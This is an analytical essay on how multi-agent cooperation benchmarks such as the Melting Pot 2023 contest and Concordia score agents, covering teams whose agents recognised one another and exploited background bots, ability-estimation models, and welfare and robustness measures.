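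With this score, a player no longer gains by exploiting others. If an evaluator of the ten-round game counts the rounds in which both players cooperate, the defector scores 0 against every co-player, including the unconditional cooperators, so the scenario that tempts players to exploit them could go back into the suite. The evaluator also avoids the old problem in welfare economics of comparing one person's gain with another's.

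Counting cooperation still does not separate tit for tat from unconditional cooperation. For that, an evaluator needs to know how agents respond to their partners. *M3-BENCH* (2026), another benchmark for language models, has a measure of reciprocation:

$$\text{recip} = \Pr(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{partner just cooperated}) - \Pr(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{partner just defected})$$

Over a mix of partners, tit for tat scores 1, while always cooperating and always defecting both score 0. The benchmark also measures forgiveness as the probability that an agent cooperates with a partner that defected two rounds ago and cooperated in the last round. This probability is 1 for tit for tat and 0 for the bots that retaliate forever.

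In the contest itself, Smith and colleagues based the cooperation scores on individual returns, which a language model assigned according to each game's outcome. They justified this by arguing that agents had to cooperate skillfully to do well individually, which is premise 2 again. They also write that defecting *typically* reduced an agent's own performance, which is weaker than "if and only if", and that the test scenarios offered several opportunities to exploit irrational behavior. The published Concordia rankings therefore depend on the same assumption as the Melting Pot rankings, although the organizers did more to make it true.

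### Deciding in advance what is cooperative

To score players on how cooperative their strategies are, designers must first define which strategies count as cooperative. This is simple in a prisoner's dilemma, where the options are already called "cooperate" and "defect". In most Melting Pot games, the same action can be cooperative or not depending on the situation. In Clean Up, a player that never cleans is a free rider if the others need help, but in scenario 0 never cleaning is best for the group. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player can use its beam to drive a rival away from the berries or to punish someone who plants the wrong color. Agapiou and colleagues recommend such punishment in a scenario where two visitors may disrupt the residents' convention. Counting every hit as uncooperative would penalize the residents for defending a convention that benefits most of them.

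Actions are even harder to label when players want different cooperative outcomes. In another Allelopathic Harvest scenario, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that all plant green. The focal agents do best by giving in, because berries ripen faster when most are the same color. But if the groups were equal in size, a player that held out for red could be obstructing cooperation or bargaining for a fair share of its benefits. Mukobi and colleagues want every benchmark of cooperation to include such conflicts. Classifying strategies only as cooperative or non-cooperative does not show who gave way or whether the resulting agreement was fair.

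Designers still have to make these judgments if they define a cooperative action as one that raises the total return. In Melting Pot's version of the game of Chicken, two players who both choose the peaceful option, "dove", get 3 points each. If one switches to the aggressive option, "hawk", it gets 5 and the other gets 2. The total rises from 6 to 7, so the switch counts as cooperative under this definition, even though the other player loses a point. A designer who requires that nobody lose out would call the same move exploitation.

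Labels chosen in advance may also fail to cover what agents do. Smith and colleagues modeled their bots on common human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues expect groups of artificial agents to find solutions, good and bad, that differ from those of human communities, since learning algorithms often solve problems in ways their designers did not foresee. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) write in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that researchers still poorly understand how intelligent agents in complex environments come to improve their well-being jointly. If a population found a new way to share the work in Clean Up, its returns would immediately include the extra apples, while a score based on a fixed list of cooperative strategies might not count it.

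## Exploitation of background players in the 2023 contest

The contest's score did not depend on what happened to the bots. After ranking the teams, Trivedi and colleagues checked how the bots had fared with the top 12 submissions. They compared the focal agents' returns in each substrate, looked at the bots' returns with each team, and watched videos of the games.

Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns. The organizers concluded that these teams had tuned their agents to earn reward and work with one another, but the agents failed to cooperate with the bots. The problem was particularly severe among hand-written policies. In one video from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents remove the only bot from the game and then share the territory. The organizers do not name the team in the video, but the winning entry's rules would produce much the same behavior.

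### How the winning agents recognized one another

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote all its agents' rules by hand, and the most elaborate were for Territory: Rooms.

In that game, a player claims a wall by touching it with a brush or by firing a beam of paint at it. Once the paint has dried for 25 steps, the wall earns its owner an average of 0.01 points per step. Players also have a zapping beam that permanently removes a player after two hits, and that player's walls immediately become unclaimed.

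According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, all of the team's agents open with the same sequence of turning and firing the paint beam. Each agent watches its neighbors and assumes that any player who does not perform the sequence is a bot. An agent can usually see only four of the eight other players at the start, so the team added a greeting. When two players first see each other, each must fire the paint beam to show that it is focal. Focal agents use the beam only for signaling and have at most eight others to greet, so a player that fires it more than eight times must be a bot.

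An agent then claims the nearest wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a bot. From step 70, or earlier if a bot comes in, it also breaks through walls to reach unclaimed and bot-owned walls in other rooms. When it can reach a bot, it tries to get the bot within range of the zapping beam. It avoids the squares that the bot can hit and tracks when the bot last fired, because the bot must wait before firing again. After being hit, or while waiting to fire again, the agent retreats as far as it can from every bot in view.

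None of these rules depends on whether the bot has attacked anyone, so an idle bot gets the same treatment as an aggressive one.

The agents also attacked other players in Allelopathic Harvest, though the purpose of these attacks is harder to classify. Planting a berry turns a player the color of that berry. In the version of the entry that favored red, agents on their way to the berries zapped any green player within range. Two quick hits remove the victim for 25 steps, on top of the 10-point penalty. Since the focal agents all planted red, this rule mostly affected background players, but it could also serve to punish players for planting the wrong color.

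The team did not use recognition in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agents collected red tokens, which stand for defection, and took green ones only when they saw no red. They sought out the nearest player once they had at least two tokens of one color. Two agents that each add two red tokens to their starting pair earn about 1.7 points each when they meet, compared with 2.7 if they each add two green ones. This may help explain why the winning submission did so poorly in that game.

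### Getting the bots to clean

The organizers describe a milder case from Clean Up, in a scenario where the bots start cleaning if a focal agent does. The focal agents first line up, which lets them recognize one another, then get the bots to start cleaning and switch to eating apples themselves. The organizers did not consider this outcome necessarily antisocial. They again do not name the team, but both hand-written entries in the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* began Clean Up by lining up.

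Marlshmallows' agents line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line harvest for the rest of the episode. A cleaner leaves the river if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has seen enough other players in the water during that time (two for one cleaner, three for the other). If three bots are cleaning, both cleaners therefore leave to eat. They return when they have seen no apples for three steps. The other hand-written entry, by the team monkey_king, counts its members at step 30. If there are at least four, one cleans, another cleans when necessary, and the rest eat.

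These agents are identical, and each agent's place in the line determines its job, so every team has a cleaner no matter which focal agents are randomly drawn. The agents divide the work during the test, as Leibo and colleagues intended.

### What the focal return rewards

These cases mix three kinds of behavior:

- *Cooperation within the group.* The focal agents spare one another, share territory or divide up the work.
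- *Harm to outsiders.* The bots end up worse off than they would have been with other co-players.
- *Profit from fixed habits.* The focal agents gain because a bot behaves predictably, for example by never fighting back or by cleaning whenever others do.

They can occur separately, as the following cases show.

| Case | Cooperation within the group | Harm to the bots | Profit from fixed habits |
|---|---|---|---|
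| Several agents remove an aggressive bot and share its walls | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several agents remove an idle bot and share the room | Yes | Yes, but its return stays at zero | Yes |
| Several agents get reciprocating bots to clean | Yes | Depends on the comparison | Yes |
| One visitor defects against unconditional cooperators | No | Yes | Yes |

The focal return rewards cooperation within the focal group whenever it raises the group's average. It also rewards the focal agents for taking advantage of a bot's fixed habits, whether the bot gains or loses. Harming a bot raises the return only if it frees up something the focal agents can use, such as walls.

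Suppose eight focal agents share a map with one peaceful bot. Left alone, the bot would hold 20 walls for the last 900 steps and earn 180 points from them. Instead, the focal agents break in, destroying two of the walls, remove the bot, and hold the other 18 for the same 900 steps. The bot loses 180 points and the focal agents gain 162, or about 20 each, so their score rises even though the total return of all players falls by 18.

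### Were the attacks self-defense?

Agapiou and colleagues trained some of the bots in Territory: Rooms alongside agents that got extra reward for zapping, and these bots learned to invade their neighbors' rooms. In one public scenario, a single focal agent faces eight of them and has to defend itself. Permanently removing an attacker is an effective defense.

But the winning agents also attacked bots that had done nothing. An evaluator could measure how much of a team's violence is defensive by placing the team's agents among peaceful bots and recording who shoots first. For another map, Territory: Inside Out, Agapiou and colleagues built suitable bots that claim a moderate territory and mostly tolerate their neighbors. The four public scenarios of Territory: Rooms contained only aggressive and idle bots, so a team that tuned its agents on them never saw the downside of attacking a peaceful,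 productive neighbor.

The designers had anticipated attacks on idle bots. In their notes on a similar scenario in Territory: Open, they call it rational for a focal agent to claim every wall on the map once it has removed all its potential competitors.

A related defense of the winning entry is that the contest was supposed to test whether agents can resist exploitation. An agent that hesitates may lose its room to an aggressor, so attacking first could be part of a sound strategy. With hand-written agents, an evaluator could easily check this by deleting only the rule for attacking bots that have not yet attacked, then running the program against the aggressors again. A sharp drop in focal return would support the defense somewhat, at least for scenarios with aggressors, while an unchanged return would show that the agents did not need to attack first to protect themselves.

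The entry by monkey_king shows that agents can be more selective. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents try to cooperate, and they switch to defection only after others defect repeatedly. In Territory: Rooms, they guard their rooms between steps 35 and 100. If a neighbor paints their walls, they paint the neighbor's in return, and they zap players who break in. After step 200, however, an agent that sees mostly unclaimed walls in the room above breaks in and attacks whoever is there, which is probably an idle bot.

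### Did the contestants do anything wrong?

The contestants did what the organizers had asked for. AIcrowd told them that focal per-capita reward would decide the ranking. Its *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* allowed them to "implement, train, and design agents in their preferred manner", as long as the agents did not connect to outside resources during the evaluation. The organizers explicitly allowed agents to signal through their actions in the game, which is how the winning agents recognized one another, but banned all other communication between agents.

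This is a good defense of the contestants, but it doesn't show that the ranking measured cooperation. An evaluator could re-rank the same entries by the total return of all players, without running new games if the organizers kept the bots' returns. A very different order would mean that the choice of objective had largely decided who won. Finding out which team was best at promoting welfare would require a new contest, because the teams would have built different agents if the bots' returns had counted.

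### Were the bots just weak?

The bots can earn low returns even when the focal agents do not harm them. The altruistic bots in Clean Up rarely eat, even when the other players cooperate. The idle bots in Territory: Rooms never claim a wall, so they earn nothing no matter who they play with.

This can explain why the bots' returns were low in general, but not why they were lower with some teams than with others, since every team faced the same bots in the same scenarios. The organizers' comparison between teams therefore shows which teams were worse for the bots, but it can't show whether the bots would have been better off without any of them.

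For that, an evaluator needs the bots' return with a neutral agent in the focal places. The effect of a focal population $f$ on the bots is then

$$\Delta(f) = \bar{R}_{\text{bots}}(f) - \bar{R}_{\text{bots}}(f_0)$$

where $\bar{R}_{\text{bots}}(f)$ is the mean return per bot when $f$ fills the focal places, and $f_0$ is the neutral population. A negative value means that the bots did worse with the team's agents than with the neutral ones.

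Leibo and colleagues made a similar comparison between their baselines and found that, on average, bots earned more alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones trained with the same algorithm. The main exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, where the prosocial agents had not learned to play properly and so made poor partners. The comparison left out resident scenarios because they had too few bots for a large sample. An evaluator of the contest would have to include these scenarios and run more episodes, because the video of two agents removing the only bot probably comes from one of them.

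The result also depends on which agent counts as neutral. Take some invented returns for the reciprocating bots in Clean Up:

| Who fills the focal places | Mean return per bot |
|---|---|
| Agents that do nothing | 0 |
| Agents that get the bots to clean, then only eat | 40 |
| Agents that take turns cleaning | 80 |

Among idle agents, nobody starts cleaning and no apples grow. Agents that get the bots to clean raise each bot's return by 40 over that baseline, but each bot would get another 40 if the agents took turns cleaning. It seems reasonable to call this unfair, but the agents in Territory: Rooms could be accused of much worse, because a peaceful bot that loses all its walls there does worse than it would beside either an idle or a tolerant neighbor.

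Comparing returns with those from even a good neutral agent would miss attacks on idle bots, because their return is zero before and after an attack. To detect these attacks, the evaluator would have to count how often focal agents remove bots from the game and record who attacked first.

### Why the organizers did not expect this

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal and background players. They had not anticipated hand-written policies, and some teams found the loophole. They later thought scoring entries on several measures of welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behavior.

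The assumption was plausible for agents that train only with one another, because they get no reward for telling outsiders from teammates. But a programmer knows that the test will include bots that do not know the team's signal. AIcrowd had invited "creative MARL solutions" (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning), but the rules did not require contestants to use learning.

However, some of the teams that did use learning had similar ideas. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* gives several examples:

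- MeltingTeam believed that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the bots. It found the two groups too hard to tell apart from images, so it trained its agents simply to cooperate.
- The team called rookie combined a learned policy with hand-written strategies. In Territory: Rooms, its agents first painted only the middle of the wall on each side and looked for players doing the same. They then tried to take over other players' territory.
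- Tess-v1 trained its agents in Territory: Rooms with a reward of 1 for removing another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall.

Teams could also train their agents with the bots from the public scenarios, so that the agents might learn to recognize the bots themselves. MeltingTeam tried this but found that it slowed training and did not help much. So hand-written agents may have exploited the bots more because recognition was easier to program than to train. Tešić and colleagues suspect that some learned entries also owed their high scores to scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage.

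Banning hand-written policies would therefore have reduced the problem without removing its cause. Banning coordination would not have been a good solution either, because all focal agents in a game came from the same team and were supposed to cooperate with one another in resident scenarios. In the Neural MMO Challenge, another contest held that year, the rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2023* prohibited code that "makes alliances with other participants' policies".

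The organizers could instead make it harder for agents to recognize their teammates by adding bots that copy the opening moves of the players around them. An agent that spares only its teammates would then mistake some bots for teammates and spare them too. But an agent that attacks everyone, or a visitor with no teammates, could still exploit the bots.

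## Separating cooperative ability from general competence

The bots' returns can show who lost out when a team scored highly, but not which skills earned the score. A team may score highly because its agents are good at returning favors or because they find apples faster. For the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues tried to tell such explanations apart statistically. They tagged each of the 51 held-out scenarios with the abilities they thought it demanded, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. An entry that does well in general but badly on the scenarios tagged "reciprocity" is probably poor at reciprocating.

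### Working backwards from scores to abilities

They used a method called a measurement layout, and *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) explains how to build one. The analyst first lists what each task demands, then writes a formula that predicts an agent's score from those demands and the agent's abilities. Nobody can observe the abilities directly, so a computer searches for the ones that best explain the scores. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a spread of possible values for each ability and shifts probability towards those that fit the data. It produces an estimate of each ability with an interval around it.

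The analyst also has to decide how several demands in one task combine. They are compensatory if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which applies measurement layouts to office work, gives the example of someone who makes up for a poor memory for future tasks by planning carefully. Other tasks have bottlenecks, where one missing ability spoils the result however strong the others are.

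### One model per entry

Tešić and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 26 entries from 12 teams. They averaged the results in blocks of five episodes, which gave most entries 16 results per scenario and 816 in total. The eight weaker entries played fewer episodes and had 204 each. The model requires results between 0 and 1, so they rescaled them, and a 1 no longer means the level of the best baseline.

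Each of the 16 tags is either present or absent in a scenario. "Time pressure", "partner choice" and "ostracism" applied to exactly the same scenarios, and "teaching" and "sanctioning" also applied to the same scenarios as each other. Tešić and colleagues kept one tag from each group, which left 13. They then dropped the six tags that were not associated with lower scores, because they reasoned that a real demand makes a task harder. The remaining seven were prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

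In a slightly condensed notation, the predicted score in scenario $i$ is

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = (1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

where

- $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if scenario $i$ has demand $j$ and 0 if it does not;
- $\theta_j$ is the entry's ability to meet demand $j$, between 0 and 1;
- $\rho$ is the entry's *base chance*, also between 0 and 1, which stands in for every demand that is absent.

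Each demand therefore contributes one factor to the product, which is the ability if the demand is present and the base chance if it is absent. Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them keeps the whole product low. This is a strong assumption for Melting Pot, where an agent that can't teach others its convention may do just as well by adopting theirs.

An entry with a base chance of 0.9 has a predicted score of $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, in a scenario with none of the seven demands. If the scenario has one demand and the entry's ability to meet it is 0.5, the prediction falls to $0.9^6 \times 0.5$, or about 0.27.

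Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as an entry's probability of success when no demands are present. But under their formula, that probability is the base chance to the seventh power, so small differences in the base chance matter a lot. The estimates for the 26 entries run from about 0.74 to 0.85, and the corresponding predictions for a scenario without demands run from 0.12 to 0.32.

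### The profiles

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, but their abilities were less impressive. Entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or time pressure, and some lower-scoring entries did better than some of the leaders on prosocial newcomers, convention following and reciprocity.

Tešić and colleagues conclude that some entries succeeded through general competence, or at least without the prosocial abilities included in the model. They think the leading entries plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward those abilities. They had the hand-written winner in mind, but several trained entries had similarly high base chances.

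The estimated abilities are harder to compare between entries than they look, because they depend on each entry's base chance. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity, the other six factors all equal the base chance. Suppose two entries both average 0.12 in such scenarios, one with a base chance of 0.85 and the other with 0.75. Reproducing that score in the model requires a reciprocity ability of 0.32 for the first and 0.67 for the second, so the entry with the lower base chance gets more than twice the ability for the same results.

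Comparing the scores that the estimates imply is safer. The upper half of this table gives published estimates for three entries, and the lower half gives the resulting predictions. Team 1's entry had the best overall score in the contest, and Team 9's was one of the eight weaker entries.

| | Team 1, entry 3 | Team 4, entry 17 | Team 9, entry 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.806 | 0.769 |
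| Visitor ability | 0.974 | 0.518 | 0.572 |
| Reciprocity ability | 0.416 | 0.834 | 0.600 |
| Convention-following ability | 0.570 | 0.698 | 0.627 |
| Predicted score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Predicted score, visitor only | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Predicted score, reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Predicted score, convention following only | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The entries from Team 4 and Team 9 both have higher reciprocity ability than the winner. Where reciprocity matters, Team 4's entry should outscore the winner, but Team 9's has a lower predicted score. Both entries also have higher convention-following ability than the winner, but neither has a higher predicted score where conventions matter.

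The visitor row doesn't fit well with the claim that the leaders' edge came from scenarios without demands. Team 1 leads Team 4 by 0.07 when there are no demands and by 0.19 when the only demand is "visitor". At least against Team 4, the winner's biggest advantage came in scenarios with one of the seven tags. But "visitor" is an odd ability, because the tag only records that the bots are in the majority. A visitor can do well by fitting in with the bots or by exploiting them, and the estimate of 0.974 is compatible with either.

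### What the base chance contains

The base chance measures how an entry does when the seven retained demands are absent, but the entry may still need to cooperate in those cases. The original 16 tags included "defense" and "flexibility", which are not among the seven. An earlier analysis by Trivedi and colleagues found the winning entry very good at both. In the later model, a high score in a scenario that calls for defense can only raise the base chance or one of the seven abilities. Part of what looks like general competence may therefore be skill at resisting exploitation, which the organizers considered part of cooperating well.

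A tag can mark a real demand without lowering scores. If the demand is also too hard for the baselines, the top of the baseline range drops and the entries' normalized scores may stay high, so the tag appears to make no difference. A demand also stops lowering scores once agents can meet it. Tešić and colleagues recommend that future tags ideally correlate negatively with performance, but an analyst who follows this advice will tend to discard tags for abilities that the tested agents have.

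A high base chance may also mostly reflect a high average score. Most of the demands are absent from most scenarios, so the base chance appears several times in nearly every prediction. If an entry doubles its score in every scenario, each of the seven factors in the product is multiplied by $2^{1/7}$, a rise of about 10%. A base chance of 0.75 becomes 0.83, and an ability of 0.60 becomes 0.66.

The first change would be easy to see in the published results, but the second would not, because the winning entry's 94% interval is narrow for the base chance (0.831 to 0.842) and wide for forgiveness (0.65 to 0.97). An entry that was better at everything could therefore seem to differ from the others only in its base chance. Tešić and colleagues found roughly this pattern for teaching, forgiveness and time pressure. Being better at everything can't explain the winner's low reciprocity, which points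 to some real weakness.

Some intervals are wide because only a handful of scenarios have the corresponding tags, as Tešić and colleagues acknowledge. The narrow intervals are probably too narrow, because the model treats each block of five episodes as separate evidence. Sixteen blocks from one scenario reveal much less about an ability than one block from each of 16 scenarios would.

Another difficulty is that Tešić and colleagues left out any entry whose scores the model predicted poorly. They required an $R^2$ above 0.25, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the entry's average. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid explaining noise, but it would also remove the kind of all-round cooperator that the contest was looking for. If an entry copes with every demand as well as it plays without any, all its abilities equal its base chance, so the model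 predicts the same score in every scenario and $R^2$ is about zero.

### Ability or familiarity with a game?

A tag can also reflect performance in particular games rather than a general ability. Trivedi and colleagues list the behaviors that each substrate should elicit, and convention following appears only for Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest. If the tags follow the same pattern, an entry that plays Allelopathic Harvest badly for any reason will seem bad at following conventions. The team that mixed up red and blue in that game could get a low estimate for convention following because of that programming mistake.

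The winner's reciprocity score has the same ambiguity. The code shows that its agents preferred to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a low estimate makes sense, and it is encouraging that the estimate reflects this. But the model can't distinguish an inability to reciprocate from poor play in one game. Tešić and colleagues left the substrates out of the model because they had too little data, and they suggest adding them later as biases, meaning features that affect performance but aren't part of what the task demands.

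Even with perfect tags, the base chance would combine several causes of success. An entry can do well without meeting any prosocial demand because it navigates efficiently, because its programmers understood the rules, or because it exploits passive bots. A high score may not require any skill, as the random agent's success in Collaborative Cooking showed. The profiles therefore support the claim that high scores did not require high reciprocity, but they don't establish that general competence compensated for low reciprocity.

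### How well the models predict

A model that explains scores well should also predict scores it was not fitted to. Tešić and colleagues fitted each model to 80% of an entry's results and tested it on the remaining 20%. For most entries, the model's predictions were more accurate than always predicting the average. It did about as well as linear regression and slightly worse than two more flexible methods, XGBoost and TabPFN, which predict scores from the tags without estimating abilities.

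This was an easy test, however, because the split was between blocks of episodes, and nearly every scenario in the test data also appeared in the training data. Good predictions show that the tags capture some of the differences between these 51 scenarios. To test whether the profiles carry over to new situations, the analysts would have to hold out whole scenarios.

The earlier analysis for the contest report came closer to this. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, it covered eight entries and used a single average per scenario, so each test scenario was new to the model of that entry. The model had eight abilities, one for each of the four substrates and one for each of the tags "resident", "visitor", "defense" and "flexibility". It turned the difference between each ability and the corresponding demand into a number between 0 and 1, then multiplied the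 results together. The drawback was the small amount of data. With 10% of 51 scenarios held out, each test used about five scenarios per entry, and the analysts repeated it only three times.

They measured the errors by squaring the gap between predicted and actual scores and averaging the squares, so smaller numbers are better.

| Entry | Simple mean | Measurement layout | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
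| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Team 2, entry 6 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Team 4, entry 16 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Team 3, entry 12 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Team 5, entry 8 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Team 8, entry 18 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Team 6, entry 10 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Team 11, entry 26 | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Average as printed | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
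| Average recalculated from the rows | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

The printed average for the simple mean does not match the values in its column. The most likely explanation is a misprint in the last row, since changing 0.120 to 0.012 would bring the average to 0.042. With that correction, the layout only ties with the simple mean for Team 11, as it does for Team 6. The layout's average error is lower than the simple mean's either way, by about 36% if the correct value is 0.012 and by 52% if it is 0.120.

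XGBoost halves the layout's error again, though the comparison is somewhat unfair. It learned from all 408 results from the eight entries, while each layout had only its own entry's results. XGBoost could therefore learn about a scenario from other entries' scores.

In both analyses, other methods predict at least as well as a measurement layout, so the case for a layout rests on interpretability. That makes the quality of the tags even more important. XGBoost can use a mislabeled tag without predicting any worse, but a layout turns the same tag into an "ability" with a misleading name. For example, the estimates that Tešić and colleagues report for time pressure could just as well be labeled "partner choice" or "ostracism", because the three tags have the same value in every scenario.

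### Tags fixed before the contest

For the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues fixed the tags while designing the games, before anyone had entered, so they could not have chosen tags to suit the results. They reported the effects of all the tags and found that most lowered scores. Five of them (persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behavior) each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the contest tested the abilities it was meant to test.

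It is some evidence, but there are only five substrates and eight tags. Pub Coordination is the only substrate tagged "coordination", "hidden information" or "social networks". If the test scenarios inherited their substrates' tags, the scores alone can't show which of the three made that game hard, or whether something else about choosing a pub did. Reality Show has the same tags as Labor Collective Action plus "convention following", so the estimated effect of that tag depends largely on how two very different games compare.

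If scores in a haggling scenario are scaled to a theoretical maximum that agents can't reach, "negotiation" will seem to be a difficult demand however well they negotiate.

Not all the tags describe cooperation. Smith and colleagues define negotiation as getting the best outcome for oneself through communication, which could include driving a hard bargain with a weaker partner. "Calculation" means reasoning about payoffs, which is a general skill. Including a tag like this is a good idea because the model can then represent general competence separately, whereas the Melting Pot analysis includes it in the base chance.

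To estimate each agent's abilities, Smith and colleagues returned to the earlier practice of keeping only the tags that went with lower scores. They also added the substrates and the resident and visitor roles to the model, and raised the minimum $R^2$ for including an agent to 0.35. In the resulting profiles, the best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. The layouts again predicted about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost. For some agents, every method did worse than guessing the average.

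Fixing tags in advance solves only part of the problem, because scenarios with different tags usually differ in many other ways. To address this, designers could build pairs of scenarios that differ in only one demand. Melting Pot already has some pairs that nearly do this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone visitor meets unconditional cooperators in one public scenario and unforgiving retaliators in another. Both scenarios have the same map, rules and number of players, so an agent's skill at finding tokens and partners helps it in both.

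Suppose entry A earns 60 points among the unconditional cooperators and 30 among the retaliators, while entry B earns 45 and 40. A has the higher average, 45 against 42.5, but its score drops by half when the bots can retaliate, while B's drops by only a ninth.

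## Reporting welfare and robustness separately

The averages for entries A and B also leave out what the bots earned. A paper could report the bots' return next to the focal return, along with a measure of how well the agents perform among hostile players. The designers' aims already went beyond a single average. Leibo and colleagues wanted a population to do well in many social situations, to get on with strangers, and to behave in a way that would still work if everyone did the same. They kept the focal return as the primary measure and proposed a few secondary ones. Several quantities could serve as additional measures, though some reward strange behavior when used alone.

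### Measures of welfare

The simplest measure is the total return of all players. In the notation for the focal per-capita return, it is

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i = m\,\bar{R} + (N-m)\,\bar{R}_{\text{bots}}, \qquad \bar{R}_{\text{bots}} = \frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-c_i)\,R_i$$

where $\bar{R}_{\text{bots}}$ is the background per-capita return, the mean return per bot. A paper that prints both means and the number of players on each side therefore gives its readers the total as well. A total alone does not let them recover the two means.

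To measure how evenly the bots share their returns, Leibo and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, and subtract it from 1:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|r_i^{+} - r_j^{+}\right|}{2n\sum_{i} r_i^{+}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of bots and $r_i^{+}$ is the return of bot $i$, with negative returns counted as zero. In the invented Clean Up episode where the four bots collect 10, 20, 5 and 15 apples, $Q$ is 0.75. It is 1 if all bots earn the same. If only one bot earns anything, Leibo and colleagues' formula gives $1/n$, or 0.25 with four bots, although they write that $Q$ is 0 in that case. If no bot has a positive return, as with the idle bots in Territory: Rooms, $Q$ is undefined. $Q$ also does not depend on the total return, so four bots with one apple each get 1.

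Two other measures combine the size of the returns with their distribution. *Nash welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the players' gains instead of adding them. *Worst-off welfare*, often called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is the lowest return of any player:

$$W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_{i=1}^{N}(R_i - d_i), \qquad W_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i$$

The number $d_i$ is player $i$'s *disagreement point*, the return the player would get if cooperation failed. No player's return may be lower than this. Taking the $N$th root of the product gives an amount per player. In the Clean Up episode, the three focal agents collect 120, 90 and 60 apples. The mean over all seven players is about 46, the seventh root of Nash welfare with disagreement points of zero is about 27, and the worst-off player has 5.

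A paper probably doesn't need all of these. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on two-player games, compared total, Nash and worst-off welfare and found that they largely agreed, so its main text covers only the total. The exception was Chicken, where mutual cooperation often has the same total as an outcome in which one player gives way. In Melting Pot's version, a hawk and a dove earn 5 and 2, while two doves earn 3 each. The hawk and dove have the higher total, by 7 to 6, and the higher Nash welfare with disagreement points of zero, by 10 to 9. Only worst-off welfare is higher for the two doves, by 3 to 2.

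### Measures of robustness

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent as robust to exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other player is uncooperative. In Melting Pot, an evaluator can look for the results of this behavior in three ways.

One measure of robustness is the lowest score in any scenario, $\min_j s_j$. Unlike an average, it doesn't let high scores in a few scenarios make up for a very low score in another. But the lowest of 51 averages tends to be low partly by chance, so the mean of the lowest five or ten would be more stable. If the scores are raw returns rather than normalized scores, the minimum usually comes from the scenario with the least reward available, however well the agents play it.

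Another measure is the drop from training to test, $\bar{R}_{\text{train}} - \bar{R}_{\text{test}}$. In Clean Up, prosocial V-MPO earned 188.6 per agent with its own population and 28.4 among the free riders of scenario 1, a drop of 160.2. The selfish baselines earned nothing in training but a good deal in scenario 0, where the bots cleaned for them, so their drop was negative. They were no more robust than prosocial V-MPO, because they had no training return to lose. The drop is informative only alongside the two returns it comes from. Agapiou and colleagues plot both returns throughout training, which also lets readers see whether agents get worse with strangers as they get better with each other.

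The third is the universalization test, in which one policy fills every place:

$$U(f \mid \mathcal{M}) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim f}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i(\pi, \ldots, \pi \mid \mathcal{M})\right]$$

In this test, the evaluator draws a single policy $\pi$ from the focal population $f$ and copies it $N$ times. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, OPRE did well in training and in the other scenarios but poorly on this test, because some of its agents had specialized and relied on others to do the rest. The test needs no bots, so researchers could train for it. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat it more as a way to diagnose failures than as a test of generalization. It also doesn't measure how an agent handles hostile strangers, and an agent that spares its copies but attacks everyone else passes easily.

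### Prosocial agents in 2021

Leibo and colleagues tried two of these measures, background return and equality, on their baselines. Outside the chemistry and cooking games, bots usually earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The extra reward usually did not make the bots' returns less equal. In Chicken, their returns became slightly less equal, and their average return rose a great deal. Leibo and colleagues think that bots gained by taking advantage of prosocial agents, and that there were too few of these agents for every bot to find one. If so, part of the rise in the bots' return in Chicken measures how much the focal agents gave away.

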